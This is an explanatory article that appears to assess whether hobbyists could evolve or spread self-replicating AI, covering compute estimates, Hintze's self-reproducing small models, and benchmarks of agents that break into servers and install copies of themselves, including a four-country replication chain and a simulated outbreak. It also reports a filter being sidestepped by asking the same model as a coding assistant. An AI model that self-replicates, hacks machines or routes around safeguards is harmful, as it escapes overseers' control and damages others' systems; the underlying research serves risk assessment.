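In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) reached a single figure by a slightly different method. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with an enormous effect on the economy. She compared the computing required with several quantities from biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (10¹⁶ seconds) ago. She took the nematode, a small worm, as the typical ancestor because tiny animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones.

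10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP a second each = 10²⁵ FLOP a second

10²⁵ FLOP a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A hobbyist's card manages about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years on one home card |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower limit as printed | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper limit | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10³⁰ |

The middle figure is about two billion times the age of the universe. It is quite possible for calculations like these to be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but that would hardly matter to somebody with one graphics card. Waiting for better hardware does not help much either. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, it would take about 130 years before a home computer could perform 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year.

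### Might it cost even more?

These estimates count only the computing done by brains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that a simulation would also have to compute the world in which the animals live. How much that adds depends on how detailed the world has to be. The total would only double if each animal's surroundings took as much computing as its brain, but no conceivable computer could simulate every molecule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism would help, and expect that an artificial world designed to exercise reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. Cotra mentions other omissions, such as whatever came before true neurons.

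Both estimates cover a single run of evolution on a single planet and assume that a second run would end the same way. Earth's history can't show that it would. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. A smooth path of small improvements may lead from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, so that most planets with life produce it. Or it may take so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both cases, anyone who evolved and wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the evidence looks the same. This is called an observation selection effect. If the second possibility were true, a simulator would need to run about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ Earths to expect one success.

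In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Both evolved on Earth, but the existence of sonar is better evidence that sonar is easy to evolve than the existence of people is that intelligence is. People could have wondered about sonar even if bats had never developed it, but nobody could have wondered about intelligence without having some. An engineer therefore can't infer that the two are about equally hard to evolve just because both did.

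How much to worry about this depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. This favors theories with many observers, including the view that intelligence evolves easily. Critics object to drawing such a large conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, and the details of evolution on Earth then matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose intelligence-related traits evolved on different branches from the human one. Humans could have existed even if those animals had not evolved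 these traits, so the traits are some evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

So the evolution of clever animals was probably not extremely unlikely, but it remains unclear how hard it was to get from clever animals to humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, versions of the idea that intelligence evolved only through great luck. This means 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a strict upper bound on the computing needed to evolve intelligence, though people often use it as one.

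### How much could a designer save?

The more important doubts, however, suggest that less computing would be enough. Evolution was an extremely inefficient way of producing intelligence, and nobody has to repeat it as it happened. Natural selection favored whatever left more offspring, which was often a trait unrelated to intelligence, such as a better immune system. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to grow, so a slightly cleverer animal might well leave fewer descendants. The same fatal mutations also occurred again and again. A designer could select for intelligence directly, using tests that get gradually harder. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than the search required, and that survival is a noisy test of ability because predators kill clever animals too.

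Shulman and Bostrom think these improvements could reduce the computing needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't find a basis for saying whether that might be 5, 10 or 25. A hobbyist would need a reduction of about 19.5 orders of magnitude to bring a job of 10⁴¹ FLOP within one year on a home card. The job would still take three billion years after a reduction of 10, but under two minutes after a reduction of 25, so the range alone doesn't show whether a hobbyist could do it.

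Actual AI systems narrow it somewhat. Cotra notes that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft very well, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. By her figures, animal brains did that much computing in a fraction of a second. If designers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have had roughly the abilities of an early jellyfish. Epoch AI's estimates for larger models imply that training GPT-4 took about two seconds' worth of evolution's computing, and training Grok-3 about 46 seconds' worth. Such models may or may not match people in every area, but they can write essays and computer programs, and training Grok-3 took about 14 orders of magnitude less computing than the evolution anchor.

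A hobbyist who evolves programs from scratch can't assume a saving that large. Ordinary training, such as Grok-3's, uses the model's errors to decide each change, whereas mutation changes a program at random. Language models also learn from text written by people, whose brains are the product of 600 million years of evolution. A hobbyist who starts with random code has neither advantage. Even with both, one card running for a year would provide five orders of magnitude less computing than repeating Grok-3's training requires.

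Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% chance of being the best guide to the computing required in 2020. She gave an 80% chance that less computing would be enough and a 10% chance that even evolution's computing would not be. Her lowest alternative estimate started from the computation that one human brain performs while growing up. After large adjustments, its median was about 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take one home card three million years. These figures may well be too pessimistic about later methods. Cotra's overall forecast for human-level AI centered on the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that praises much of the report, concludes that this date is no longer plausible.

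An undiscovered method might still allow a home computer to produce intelligence, but it would probably have to be at least 100,000 times more efficient than the one that produced Grok-3. Simply leaving a self-copying program to run is not a promising way to find such a method.

### Letting a language model make the changes

An obvious shortcut is to replace random mutations with a language model's suggestions. The model can propose changes that make sense as code, so fewer of them should be fatal. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Digital Red Queen*, using Core War, an old game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. They had a language model evolve a new warrior in each round and tested it against all the earlier ones. Later warriors became good at dealing with opponents in general, and this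 did not require the language model itself to improve. Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved similarly, which suggests that this kind of evolution may settle down too, although Core War may simply have one best style of play.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that AI safety researchers have underrated the danger of evolution. They define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can all undergo Darwinian evolution, and they expect that current trends may soon produce some. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. *Digital Red Queen* is a clear example of this. In their ecosystem scenario, the systems reproduce in the open, and selection depends on what helps them survive there.

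They are much more worried about the ecosystem scenario. According to The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post on the paper, they argue that selfish replication reliably leads to "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation, even in very simple systems." Variants that happened to get around any control people introduced would multiply, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Stuff reports the argument that AI would not have to wait for a chance mutation, because a language model could predict what it needs to survive and then find code that does it, as bacteria pick up useful genes from one another. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the conclusion that such systems could become dangerous well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, by taking energy and computing that people depend on.

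The philosopher Maarten Boudry published a reply in July 2026 arguing, as its title says, that AI is domesticated rather than feral, and not yet a Darwinian threat. The blogger prior probability contrasts the reply with the original paper in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. Boudry's position seems right about the experiments so far. People chose the tests in Avida and Core War, and the TJF.lol script's author could stop it by closing a window. A hobbyist also controls which programs reproduce, until the program escapes or they release it.

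Tierra supports part of the case for concern, since parasites appeared there without anyone wanting them. But they exploited other programs in the same memory, which is different from deceiving people. Deception of people would have to begin in a population that was already surviving people's attempts to remove it. Szathmáry, in an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, cites the human mind as proof of evolution's power, but on Cotra's figures evolving it took 10⁴¹ FLOP.

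The comparison with bacteria also has a weakness, which is that a hobbyist with one graphics card can't run a large population of intelligent programs. Bacteria evolve resistance quickly because they are so numerous and reproduce so fast, and the blog post imagines AI testing billions of possibilities in moments. That is realistic for the 64-byte strings in *Computational Life*, but they can only change blindly. A program that carries its own 30-billion-parameter model might choose its changes intelligently, but each copy takes up about 15 gigabytes, more than 200 million times as much space as one of those strings, and needs a powerful graphics card to run at a useful speed.

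## Small language models that train their own offspring

A home graphics card can run a large population of language models if the models are tiny. Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, worked with models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, then tried to get a 600-million-parameter model to reproduce. His models themselves reproduce, whereas in *Digital Red Queen* a language model suggested changes to other programs. A change can therefore spread among his models only if a model passes it on to a child that can also reproduce.

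A model could do this in several ways, which differ in what the child inherits and how much it costs to make.

| What the child inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a child | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | None | Copying a file | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains it | Errors in copying the program | Training a tiny model | Evolves |
| The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file | Dies out, freezes or stalls |
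| The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in copying the program | Days on a graphics card | Copies the program well and the knowledge badly |
| The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the text | A short training run | Not tested |

The study is a November 2026 preprint with a single author. Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed its work. Several of the main experiments ran only once, so they provide good evidence that a result is possible but little evidence of how often it would occur.

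### Why an exact copy cannot evolve

If every copy of a model has the same weights, selection has no differences to act on, and the millionth copy can do only what the first could. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, define evolvability as the ability to produce variants that can also reproduce. A replicator without this ability multiplies but does not adapt.

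Living things always make some errors when they copy their DNA. Greater accuracy takes more resources, and the last small improvements bring too little benefit for natural selection to favor them. A computer, by contrast, can copy a file perfectly using almost no resources.

A program that copies itself exactly can still be dangerous, as the Morris worm was. The argument also applies only to the weights, because the harness around them can vary, as it did in TJF.lol's script.

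### A program that trains its own copy

In the simplest version of Hintze's replicator, a model outputs a 1,791-byte program, which Hintze calls the genome, whenever it receives a fixed opening phrase. An outside environment, the box, runs the genome, which builds a new model with random weights and trains it on the genome's text until the model has nearly memorized that text. The box then gives the new model the opening phrase and saves its output as the next genome. As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome is used first as instructions and then as text to copy.

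Mutations come from the way language models produce text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that has memorized its genome almost always gives the right byte, but it has to do so 1,791 times in a row to make an exact copy. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring genomes were exact copies, which implies about one error in every 5,400 bytes.

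The other 17 genomes failed. In one, an error changed the name of the file from which the box was supposed to load the new model. To see whether offspring could inherit a harmless error, Hintze added a thousand bytes of comments, which Python ignores. One copy changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its children had the same misspelling.

Hintze then built a deliberately bad replicator to test whether selection could improve it. Its comments contained 48 lines that set the new model's size and training, so an error there could alter the training without breaking the program. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

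The population could hold up to 100 models. In each generation, every model could use 40 trillion FLOP, first to train itself and then to produce offspring, which took one trillion FLOP each.

offspring = 40 − cost of training (in trillions of FLOP), rounded down

The first model took 15.6 trillion units of compute to train, so it could have 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models from them at random. A model could leave more descendants only by training with less compute or copying more accurately.

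In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By the sixteenth, the share of exact copies had risen to 92%, and the error rate had fallen from about one in 950 bytes to one in 33,000. Two mutations caused this improvement, each by deleting a line break, which disabled two settings. The first made the model slightly wider, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

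The whole run needed roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would take a home graphics card about four minutes at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Tiny models use a card inefficiently, so the run would take longer in practice, but computing power is clearly no obstacle to this kind of project.

An earlier population shows how much the outcome depends on how parents are chosen. Hintze started it from the same ancestor but chose parents by how little computation their training used, without checking that their offspring worked. A mutant that had lost its settings, and so barely trained, took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

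The successful run was a single population, but it has a precedent. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognize handwritten digits and to copy a 100-bit string describing its own design, and copying errors changed its offspring's design. The population adapted, and its mutation rate also evolved. These networks were not language models, and they had more help than Hintze's because a separate network, which the researchers had trained beforehand, translated the bits into working code in a way that made fatal errors less common.

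### What the box supplies and prevents

The box provides Hintze's models with Python and a library for training neural networks, runs each genome, and prompts each new model with the right phrase. Hintze compares this to the machinery that a virus borrows from its host cell. That is a fair answer to the objection that the models do not reproduce by themselves, since no living thing reproduces without a suitable environment. But viruses find host cells all around them, whereas a stranger's computer will not already be set up to prompt a new model and run its output, so a replicator of this kind would have to bring the software to do that.

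The box is also a sandbox, because the models run code that nobody has inspected. A program inside it cannot access the network or start other processes. It can write only to its own directory and cannot read other programs' directories.

This also stops a child from copying its parent's model file instead of training. Outside the box, a random error is unlikely to produce the code for copying the file, but a mutant that could copy it would skip nearly all the work of reproducing, and selection would probably favor it strongly. The population could then become exact copiers and stop evolving.

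### Evolving a skill

So far the models had evolved only to copy themselves better. Hintze next tested whether they could acquire a skill, using single lines of descent in which the box compared several children at each step, kept the best and discarded the parent.

The task was a simple game in a world 20 cells wide. An agent had to catch falling blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. It had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so it could not tell the two sizes apart from a single reading and had to use a small memory. The genome carried the agent's controller as 64 letters, one for each combination of sensor readings and memory. Each letter specified one of 12 responses, so there were 12⁶⁴, or about 10⁶⁹, possible controllers.

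The first controller handled 47.5% of the 80 test blocks correctly. After eight steps the lineage reached 80%, above the maximum of 77.5% possible without memory. It reached a perfect score at step 107, after trying only about 2,100 controllers in 1.25 hours on one graphics card.

The lineage could find a perfect controller so quickly because every additional block earned a higher score, unlike in the Avida runs that rewarded only EQU. The genome also included code that, while training each child, replaced about one controller letter in 16 at random and left the rest of the genome alone. Most mutations therefore fell where they might be useful, and on average 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the controller.

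The controller improved about as fast without the language model. When Hintze ran the same search with an ordinary program mutating the 64 letters, the controller reached 95% after about 65 steps, compared with 94% at step 55 in the language model's lineage. A self-reproducing language model can carry an evolving skill, but in this experiment it was no better than blind search at finding one.

Anything that selection did not test got worse over time. One lineage, selected only for copying itself accurately and with little compute, carried an abridged short story in its comments. It cut the compute needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold, but lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before, because memorizing one genome did not require it. The story lost its title and, by step 300, two-fifths of its length. Another lineage began with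 models that could answer 100 factual questions. After 300 steps, errors had changed 26 of the facts in the genome, and the models could answer 84 of the questions.

Even in the block-catching lineage, some of the machinery deteriorated. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make each copy, but it persisted because selection depended only on performance in the game. At step 97, the code that varied the controller lost the ability to write three of the 12 letters. A hobbyist who evolves models this way will probably get narrow specialists, because general knowledge survives only if models keep being selected for it.

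Hintze warns that tiny replicators still deserve attention because somebody could cheaply select them for a harmful task. The block-catching result suggests that using a language model would add little to such a project.

### When the weights are the genome

Training every child from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the parent's weights. The model still output a program, but this one copied the parent's weights and changed a few at random. The child inherited the altered weights and used them to write its own copying program, along with a controller for the same game. A change to the weights could affect the controller, the copying program or both.

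This experiment had many more repeats. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights. At the highest rate, a child differed from its parent in about one weight, and at the lowest, only about one child in 31 differed at all.

The populations learned to handle a few more blocks and then stalled. Average scores at the four rates rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, and the best population reached 77%. The copying programs, meanwhile, decayed. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because fatal changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Most of the text a model wrote was copying code, so a random change that altered the text usually damaged that code rather than improving the controller.

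Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because their models stopped changing. In each, a mutation turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, so the program skipped it. Models with this mutation had an immediate advantage because none of their children inherited a fatal new change, and these models took over their populations. Hintze calls these populations frozen. He then tried preventing any child identical to its parent from reproducing, but all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

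The same thing happens in Avida, a very different system. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that Avida programs adapted best over about 15,000 generations with around 4.6 mutations per copy. When the researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell far below that, even in populations that started above it. They also ran 50 contests between programs with the best long-term rate and otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won every contest in fewer than 40 generations.

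Selection favors accurate copying because harmful mutations reduce the number of offspring immediately, while useful ones may take hundreds of generations to appear. Clune and colleagues found that the mutation rate stayed close to the best value when small changes could steadily improve a population's fitness, but fell below it when the population had to get worse before it could get better. Computer code is probably much more like the second case, since most half-finished changes to a program break it. An evolving replicator that controls its own mutation rate may therefore lower it until evolution stops.

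Hintze's populations stalled, but they used very small networks and one simple way of changing them, so altering weights at random may still be useful. In a method called evolution strategies, a training program makes many randomly altered versions of a model, scores each one, and moves the original toward the changes that scored well.

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

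*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from this method on models with billions of parameters, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as competitive with reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a model by trial and reward. But the method has two advantages that Hintze's replicators lacked. It combines information from the whole population at every step, and the program that does the copying is outside the weights, where mutations can't break it.

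A capable enough model may also be able to choose changes to its weights instead of making them blindly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave four models of different sizes access to their own weights, along with graded answers to math problems and a limited number of test runs, but blocked ordinary training. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, made no edit. The nine-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. One edit by the 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%.

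That result concerns one family of models and one kind of problem, and the large model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions. It still suggests that the trouble with Hintze's third mode comes from changing weights blindly, and that a much larger model might avoid it.

### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The genome of a tiny model can contain everything the model needs to learn. A real model's genome cannot, because the model has learned from trillions of tokens and does not store them word for word. Hintze therefore had a real model teach its child. He used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the pre-trained version of the smallest Qwen3 model, and trained it further to output a genome when prompted.

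The genome collects text written by the parent, builds a new model of the same design with random weights, and trains it on that text. For each token, the child learns to match the probabilities the parent assigns to every possible next token, which are more informative than the chosen token alone. The child also trains occasionally on the genome.

After training on two billion tokens, which took about three days on an RTX 5090, the child could copy the genome reliably. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 worked, and 11 of those were exact copies. But the child had learned much less of its parent's knowledge.

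| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard programming tasks that passed | 34% | 0% |

Hintze also gave both models seven standard tests and measured what he calls recovery.

recovery = (child's score − chance) ÷ (parent's score − chance)

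Subtracting chance matters because a model that guesses on a four-choice test gets 25% right. If the parent scored 65% and the child 39%, they would be 40 and 14 points above chance, so the child would have recovered 35% of the parent's above-chance score. The child actually recovered 36%, averaged over the seven tests.

Hintze ran one genome that a child had produced, and it trained a grandchild. But the grandchild learned from only 100 million tokens, and none of the genomes it produced worked. More training would probably have helped, since a child trained on equally little text had failed in the same way. Still, the experiment did not produce a line of real language models that could keep reproducing.

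The child might never regain some of the lost knowledge, however long it trained. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models degrade when they are trained for generation after generation on other models' output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the reason with a die. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die ten times and makes a new die that lands on each number as often as it came up in those rolls. There is a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up, and a missing number can never come up on the new die or on any die made from it.

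Repeating this eventually leaves a die with only one number. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same outcome for a language model that trains only on its own output. The model loses rare things first. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls this early collapse, and uses "late collapse" for when the output no longer resembles the original data.

Hintze's child model fits the early pattern. It could still answer half of the questions the parent had been most confident about, but only a quarter of the others. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. Adding human writing in every generation can prevent collapse. A hobbyist could download some, but the child would still need a lot of training to learn from it.

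### Too small to write it, too large to rebuild

Hintze estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would acquire about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. The estimate extends a curve well beyond the data, and it fits the factual questions better than the seven tests. On those tests, the best curve levels off at a recovery of about 41%, but a straight line fits the scores equally well, so the ceiling is uncertain too.

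Each such child would take 10 to 16 days to train, so a single generation of 100 would occupy one RTX 5090 for about four and a half years. Sixteen generations, as in the experiment with tiny models, would take about 70 years.

A more capable parent would help in one respect, because it could write its own genome. Hintze asked models to write a self-reproducing genome from a description of the box. Five of nine leading commercial and other large models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran on local hardware succeeded. Most of the larger models had only one conversation of up to five attempts, so a failure is weak evidence that a model could not do it.

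The smallest model that succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B, has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. By the rule of thumb for training costs, training a child of that size on two billion tokens would take 45 times as long, or about four and a half months on a home card, if the card had enough memory. A larger model would also need more text to learn well. The models small enough to be practical to rebuild at home therefore cannot write a replicator.

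The bind is weaker than it sounds because a replicator only has to copy its genome, not write it. Claude wrote the genome that Qwen3-0.6B passed on, and a hobbyist could ask a large model for the same help. When Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a genome directly, its provider's filter blocked the request, but the same model, working as a coding assistant, had written every genome in the main experiments. The bind mainly limits how intelligently a lineage could redesign itself once running.

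Second, the size limit applies to rebuilding a model, not to running one. Hintze concluded that models small enough to run locally cannot yet write a replicator, but Qwen3.6 27B, which he used through an online service, would fit on an RTX 5090 at four bits per weight. He did not test whether it could still write a replicator in that form. Cheaper hardware and better training methods could also ease the size limit.

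### Copying the weights and training the copy

The mode that Hintze did not test would avoid most of these drawbacks. A model would copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on a collection of text that the child also inherits. Changes to the text would provide the variation. The child would start with all its parent's abilities, so it would not need to be taught from scratch. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification," after the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

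Researchers have built parts of a self-reproducing AI. In SEAL, for example, a model writes its own training text and updates its weights, but *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) notes that the system discards the new weights after each episode. That paper describes a method in which a model writes a program to edit its own weights. If the edited model solves more test problems, it replaces the original and writes the next edit, so improvements can accumulate.

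Hintze knows of no system that inherits, mutates and selects the training text. Such a system could still have problems that he found elsewhere. Skills that selection does not test might fade, and a lineage might stop varying its text. But this mode is the most plausible of the five for a hobbyist who wants capable offspring that change, because a downloaded model is already capable and making each child takes only a file copy and a short training run.

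## Agents that copy a downloaded model

Hintze did not try copying a downloaded model's weights and then training the copy, but other researchers have tested the copying step. They connected language models to tools, asked the models to set up working copies of themselves on other computers, and counted how often they succeeded. Such copies can't evolve through their weights, but a downloaded model may be capable enough to spread without evolving.

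### What the download saves

Downloading Qwen3-32B gives a hobbyist the result of a training run about 2,200 times larger than a home graphics card could complete in a year. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model is 15 gigabytes, which takes 20 minutes to download at 100 million bits a second and another 20 to send to another machine. By comparison, Hintze's much smaller child model took three days to train.

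The models available for download have also improved. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026, rivals Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an agent. Two outside evaluations found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in software. Users can also modify it, including by removing its safety controls. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

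### What a copy has to do

A file of weights does nothing until a program loads it on a machine with enough memory. To copy itself, an agent has to reach another machine, gain the ability to run programs there, put the weights and harness on it, and start the model. The new copy must be able to do the same to another machine.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, whether an agent can copy itself, from propensity, whether it would try. Most experiments measure only capability, since the researchers tell the agent to copy itself and see how far it gets. A hobbyist can give the same instruction, so a model's lack of inclination offers little protection.

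Many models can do each step some of the time and still fail at the whole task. If there are *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, then

chance of a working copy = pⁿ

If copying takes eight steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time produces a working copy in 17% of attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in 78%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This is only a rough guide to the results to expect from the experiments, because real steps are not equally hard and agents can sometimes recover from mistakes.

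### Copying with access already given

In the simplest kind of test, the agent already has access to the machine where it must copy itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 language models the same harness and asked each to make a separate, running copy of itself, without explaining how. The target machine had only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing and install it. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its harness were both running at the end and answered requests.

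Eleven of the 32 models succeeded, the smallest with 14 billion parameters. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Each model had only ten attempts, so 10% means one success. A model small enough for a home computer can therefore succeed, but ten attempts are too few to tell us much about how reliably.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of this job and reported that the models could do few of the important parts. Pan and colleagues suspect that the harness explains some of the difference, but nobody could check because the companies had not published enough detail about theirs. Pan and colleagues' own test was also fairly easy, since the target was an undefended simulated machine on a physical server in their laboratory. Copying alone is also a weak sign of danger, because a conventional worm could carry a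 copy of a language model too. The model adds to the danger only if it helps the program spread better than the worm would alone, or do more harm when it arrives.

RepliBench, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has separate tasks for obtaining computing resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them there. The seven leading models tested did well at obtaining computing resources, including navigating the websites of companies that rent them out. They had more trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute warned that a model able to do every task separately might still fail to complete the whole process.

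The RepliBench paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 families of tasks. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the score doesn't mean the model was reliable. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts at a task has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

The institute later found that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. It still considered success in the real world unlikely, partly because models struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources.

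### Breaking in as well

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the step that Pan's group had left out. They told an agent to break into a server and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there. Each server ran a website with one easy flaw and no extra defences. The agent had to find the flaw itself.

Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights because those stay on their companies' computers, so in these tests they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results suggest how well a stronger open-weight model might do at copying itself.

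| Model giving the orders | Model it copied | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
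| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Breaking into the target was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its attempts. It then handed the copying to a second agent, which in most of these attempts failed to find the model files on the machine it had started from.

Size mattered less than in Pan's experiment. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than an earlier-generation model more than four times its size. The newer of the two 35-billion-parameter models, which are one version apart, gained full control of the server in 81% of attempts, compared with 36% for the older one. That difference is too large to be due to chance, though the difference in finished copies could be.

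Claude's success rate rose fastest. Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5 and succeeded about five times as often. In the eight-step calculation, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 97% produces about the same increase.

The group also tested whether the copies could make copies. In a simulated network, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attempts on the first target. Its copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on the second target, and their copies in 6% of attempts on the third. If each generation had only one attempt, all three would succeed about one time in a thousand.

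The researchers then tried it on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, giving one instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself, passed on the instruction and started the copy, which did the same to the third. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. This single successful run meets the full definition of self-replication, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

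### Would the copies keep multiplying?

A failed attempt doesn't necessarily destroy the copy that made it, so copies could spread even with a success rate of 6%. The three steps of the international chain took about 54 minutes each. If every attempt took that long and 6% succeeded, a copy would make one new copy about every 17 attempts, or 15 hours, on average. R would be above 1 as long as copies lasted longer than that and always had more suitable machines to attack.

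The weaker assumption is that the agent would find enough suitable machines. In Palisade's tests, every target had an easy flaw and at least one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers had told the agent where to find it. Few machines on the internet are like that. Ordinary households don't own such chips, and the companies that do have good reason to notice when someone else is using one, because each costs tens of thousands of dollars.

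The group simulated an outbreak by chaining together the measured success rates and times and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. With Opus, the simulation produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder. The number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes, faster than Mirai in its first hours. The researchers call this an upper limit and expect stronger defences to stop most attempts immediately. An outbreak could also keep up this pace only if Opus directed every copy, because Opus installs copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which is much less successful when it has to do the work itself.

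Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes another prototype worm in his newsletter. It found about 80% of the weaknesses in its environment, exploited 53% of those it found, and copied itself in 88% of the cases where it got in. Multiplying the three gives an overall rate of about 37%. The 88% figure overstates the agent's ability, because the designers gave it ready-made tools for some of the copying. Even so, this agent failed most often at breaking in, whereas the largest share of failures in Palisade's tests came during copying. Which step is hardest seems to depend on how much help the harness gives, and a hobbyist can improve a harness without improving the model.

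### Who supplies the inclination?

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, while Qwen3.6-35B refused in none of 31. The reported success rates exclude refusals, which makes sense in a test of capability but makes the models look more dangerous than they were as supplied. Including refusals lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate from 19% to 7%.

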